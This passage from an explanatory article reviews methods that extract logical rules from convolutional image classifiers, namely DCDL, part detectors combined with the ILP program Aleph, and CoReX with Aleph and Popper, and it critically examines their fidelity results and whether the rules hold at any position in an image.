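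2. Run these formulas on the images and use their outputs to learn formulas for the second layer. The labels still come from the network, so the new formulas can compensate for some of the earlier errors.
3. Replace max-pooling with "or", which requires no learning.
4. Learn a final DNF formula for the dense layer.

Each formula comes from stochastic local search, which starts with a random formula and repairs it one mistake at a time. The program picks a random patch that the formula gets wrong. If the filter accepts the patch but the formula rejects it, the program removes conditions from one clause. In the opposite case, the program adds a condition to a clause that covers the patch. It makes some of these choices at random and others to reduce the number of errors.

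For example, a clause might require pixels 1 and 4 to be bright and pixel 2 to be dark, while the filter accepts a patch in which all three are bright. Removing the condition on pixel 2 makes the clause cover that patch. If the shorter clause covers a patch that the filter rejects, a later step can add a different condition. The search runs for up to 2,000 steps and keeps the formula with the fewest errors on a separate validation set.

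The filters in the main experiments were 2 by 2 pixels, so a clause in the first layer has at most four conditions for a grey image and twelve for a colour one, whatever the size of the image. Four black-and-white pixels have only 16 possible combinations, so a complete list would be shorter than the permitted 40 clauses. A filter in the second layer receives 2 by 2 positions from eight feature maps, or 32 inputs, which have more than four billion combinations, so a search is necessary.

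### Do these rules really apply anywhere?

Burkhardt and colleagues state that the complexity of their rules depends on the filter, not the size of the image. This is true of the convolutional layers but not of the dense layer, whose formula tests feature maps at fixed positions. A larger image gives that formula more inputs, and moving an object within the image can change which of them are true.

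DCDL's formal definition of a convolutional rule begins with "there are pixels such that", which by itself would give one result for the whole image. The algorithm instead records a result at each position, producing a new feature map. Only the pooling step combines these results with "or", and only within 2-by-2 windows. The formulas therefore don't combine into a rule of the form "there is a position anywhere in the image". The filters also had a stride of two, so the convolutional rules apply only at every second row and column.

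The researchers tested DCDL on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. Each network distinguished one class from the other nine. They balanced the data so that half the images belonged to the chosen class, which means that guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The main baseline used the same learning algorithm on whole images, with the network's answers as labels. They also repeated the experiment with decision trees in place of local search. The averages over 30 runs on test images were:

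| | Digits | Clothing | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 91% | 90% | 70% |
| Fidelity of DCDL, local search | 90% | 93% | 73% |
| Fidelity of whole-image rules, local search | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| Fidelity of DCDL, decision trees | 95% | 95% | 83% |
| Fidelity of whole-image rules, decision trees | 90% | 91% | 67% |
| Accuracy of DCDL, local search | 87% | 88% | 63% |
| Accuracy of DCDL, decision trees | 90% | 89% | 66% |

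Using information from inside the network improved fidelity in every comparison, especially for decision trees on photographs, but had a smaller effect on accuracy. With local search on digits, DCDL's accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of the whole-image rules.

However, these networks were weak. A decision tree trained on the digits' pixels and correct labels was right 94% of the time, three percentage points more than the network. On photographs, DCDL with local search agreed with the network less than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Burkhardt and colleagues suspect that dithering contributed to the poor results on photographs.

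When the rules had to describe images outside the chosen class instead, the fidelity of local search on digits fell from 90% to 89% for DCDL and from 86% to 83% for whole-image rules. This fits the strip example, in which "no bar" needs many more propositional rules than "bar", although the difference here is small.

To make the rules readable, the researchers drew each clause as a small picture, with white for pixels that must be bright, black for pixels that must be dark, and grey for the rest. Since dozens of pictures are too many to inspect, they added them together. Each sum looks like a blurred prototype of a digit or a piece of clothing.

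But these pictures came from a separate network with a filter of 28 by 28 pixels, the full size of the image. Such a filter fits in only one position, so its formula is an ordinary set of pixel rules. Smaller filters did not give interpretable pictures on MNIST. The experiments therefore include some rules that apply at any position and some that people can read, but no rule with both properties.

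Adding the pictures also hides how the conditions combine. If one clause requires pixel 1 to be bright and pixel 2 to be dark, and another requires the reverse, their sum is plain grey.

### Rules about how parts are arranged

It is easier to write a readable rule that applies at any position if the rule uses units larger than pixels. Rabold and colleagues give the example of towers, whose windows are above one another, and bungalows, whose windows are side by side. A relational rule, which specifies parts and their arrangement, can distinguish the two with the condition "there are windows A and B such that A is above B", whereas highlighting the windows can't.

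Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns such rules from positive and negative examples and a list of facts about each one. The facts about a face might include "part 1 is a nose", "part 2 is a mouth" and "part 1 is above part 2". Together with the facts, the learned rules should imply that every positive example belongs to the class and that no negative one does.

The ILP program Aleph starts with one positive example and builds the most specific rule that the facts about that example allow. It then searches for a more general rule that uses only some of the first rule's conditions, removes the examples that the general rule covers, and starts again with another example.

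Rabold and colleagues used Aleph to explain three CNNs trained on collages of faces. Half the collages had the eyes, nose and mouth in their normal places, and the other half had them mixed up. To obtain facts for Aleph, the researchers trained detectors for the three kinds of part on each network's internal features, using 452 images with outlines of the parts. A program then used the midpoints of the detected regions to work out which parts were above, below, left or right of one another.

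Aleph then learned from only 100 images, with the network's answers as labels. For VGG, it produced a single rule:

- an image is a face if it contains a nose A, a mouth B and another part C, with A above B and C above A.

Its fidelity was 99.60% on 1,998 test images. The rules for the other two networks, AlexNet and ResNeXt, reached 99.05% and 99.75%. Always giving the same answer would have scored about 50%.

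This is an impressive result for one rule, but the task was easy. Two interchangeable eyes, a nose and a mouth can fill four places in only 12 ways, and one of those is correct. The rule requires something above the nose and a mouth below it, so the nose must be in the middle and the mouth at the bottom, which leaves the other two places for the eyes. The networks were right more than 99% of the time, so any rule that picked out the correct arrangement would have had high fidelity.

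The result also doesn't show that the networks compare the positions of parts. The researchers pasted the parts where the original faces had them, so a network could have checked for a nose near the middle of the image and a mouth at a fixed place below it. Moving the whole face to a corner would help distinguish these explanations. The rule would still classify the image as a face if the detectors found the parts, but a network that relied on fixed positions might not.

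The detectors didn't need to be precise. The area shared by the detected and true regions, divided by the total area they cover together, was as low as 0.23. For two regions of 100 pixels, this means that they share about 37. The midpoints were evidently still accurate enough to determine which part was above another. But the method assumes one nose, one mouth and two eyes, all of roughly constant size, which would be a poor assumption for ordinary photographs.

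### Can the network's own filters serve as parts?

CoReX, the system presented in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024), does not need outlines. It treats each filter in the last convolutional layer as a concept. To locate a concept in an image, it passes the class score backwards through the network, dividing each unit's score among the units that contributed to it, in proportion to their contributions. If two units contributed 4 and 2 to a unit with a score of 3, they receive 2 and 1. The pixels that receive the most through a filter mark that filter's region.

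CoReX then calculates which relations hold between the regions, using a supplied list that includes direction, distance, contact and overlap. Aleph uses these relations to learn rules such as "it is a teapot if the spout is right of the handle". People name the filters afterwards by looking at pictures, so names like "spout" need the same checks as ERIC's.

Rules learned with Aleph had between 98.6% and 100% fidelity on face collages, photographs of men and women, teapots and vases, and images of colon tissue. But these figures appear to come from the images Aleph learned the rules from. The researchers learned a new set of rules even for the images they call test data. Aleph also stores any positive example it can't cover with a general rule as a separate case, so near-perfect agreement on those images is weak evidence of fidelity on new ones.

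Both studies used face collages and VGG. The one that trained part detectors needed only one rule, whereas the CoReX rules for the training collages involved 44 filters. CoReX's widest rule covered only 44 of the 257 images that the network classified as faces. VGG's filters evidently don't correspond neatly to eyes, noses and mouths.

A rule can also fail because a part it needs is missing from the facts. In one picture that the network correctly classified as a teapot, the spout wasn't among the most relevant concepts, so CoReX left it out of the facts and the rules failed to recognise the teapot. If a rule needs three parts and a detector finds each one 95% of the time, it will find all three in only about 86% of images, assuming independent errors.

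A rule about how parts are arranged can still depend on which way the object faces. "The spout is right of the handle" remains true when the teapot moves, but becomes false when it faces the other way. Finzel and colleagues acknowledge that this rule describes only a subgroup of teapots.

#### Does the network use the relation?

Finzel and colleagues also switched off the filters mentioned in the rules and measured the network's F1 score, which combines the rates of missed and false detections into a number between 0 and 1. They compared this with switching off only filters that had been irrelevant from the start. On the training collages, the score fell from 0.992 to 0.299. On teapots, it stayed at 1.000, so the network could recognise them without any of the ten filters in its rules, possibly because other filters took over.

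The researchers conclude that the arrangement of concepts contributes to the classifier's performance. Their experiment doesn't test this, because switching off a filter removes a part, not the relation between parts. A better test would move the spout to the other side of the handle and leave both parts visible. If the network's answer never changed, the relation would be a poor explanation of that answer, even if it were true of most teapots.

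They also asked four people with birdwatching experience to rank explanations of bird classifications. Explanations that combined pictures and rules ranked higher than pictures alone or rules alone, as did official descriptions of the species. Agreement between the raters was moderate for sparrows but low for blackbirds. The official descriptions contain no information about the network, so their high ranking suggests that the raters judged how well an explanation describes a bird rather than how well it explains the network's answer.

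CoReX helped to find one suspicious case, in which a small group of photographs satisfied a rule that depended on an artefact at the image border. When the researchers prohibited that concept, Aleph found other rules that covered all the previous examples except one outlier. This changed only the rules, so if the network relied on the border before, it still did afterwards.

### What does the variable stand for?

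A rule can be first-order and still depend on position. In the rule "For every image X, X shows a street if the crowd filter is active on X and the grass filter is not", the variable X stands for a whole image. Rules in NeSyFOLD's programs have this form. If the condition were "pixel 305 of X is bright", the rule would still be first-order, but moving the object could make it fail.

The only variable in CoReX's teapot rule also stands for the image. The rule still applies when the teapot moves because "right of" compares the positions of the spout and the handle, and the result is the same when both shift together. If each filter marks at most one region per image, the rule is equivalent to a propositional rule with one condition, "the spout is right of the handle". A tabular method could learn it from a table with a column for every relation between every pair of filters.

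A rule needs variables for parts when an image can contain several parts of the same kind. Numbering a building's windows would recreate the problem of the clinic's drug columns, but the rule for towers avoids this by using the variables A and B.

### What the search costs

A table of relations would be very wide. On the training collages, 348 filters passed CoReX's relevance threshold, which makes 348 × 347 = 120,756 ordered pairs for each relation. Aleph narrows the search by considering only facts that hold in the example it starts from. Rabold and colleagues had a much smaller search, with three kinds of part and two relations. Two relations were enough because "right of" and "below" are the reverse of "left of" and "above". This approach required them to outline the parts.

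| Method | What people supply besides labelled images | Limit on the search | Fidelity | Images used to measure fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCDL with local search | Nothing | 2,000 steps per formula | 73% to 93% | New images |
| Part detectors with Aleph | Outlines of parts, four relations | 100 images, three kinds of part | 99.05% to 99.75% | Test images, apparently including the 100 |
| CoReX with Aleph | A list of relations | Filters above a relevance threshold | 98.6% to 100% | Apparently the images used to learn the rules |
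| CoReX with Popper | A list of relations | 30 minutes per experiment | 84.6% to 100% | Apparently the images used to learn the rules |

Popper is a newer ILP program that proposes a rule, tests it, and uses each failure to exclude other rules. On the training collages, one version of the search reached a fidelity of 87.5% with three filters. Aleph reached 98.6% but used 44. It isn't clear how much of that gap in fidelity a longer search would close.

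On teapots, the same version of Popper also used three filters but matched the network on all 331 pictures. It had hundreds of filters and a long list of relations to choose from, so a few combinations could fit 331 pictures partly by coincidence. The rules therefore need testing on teapots and vases that were not used in the search.
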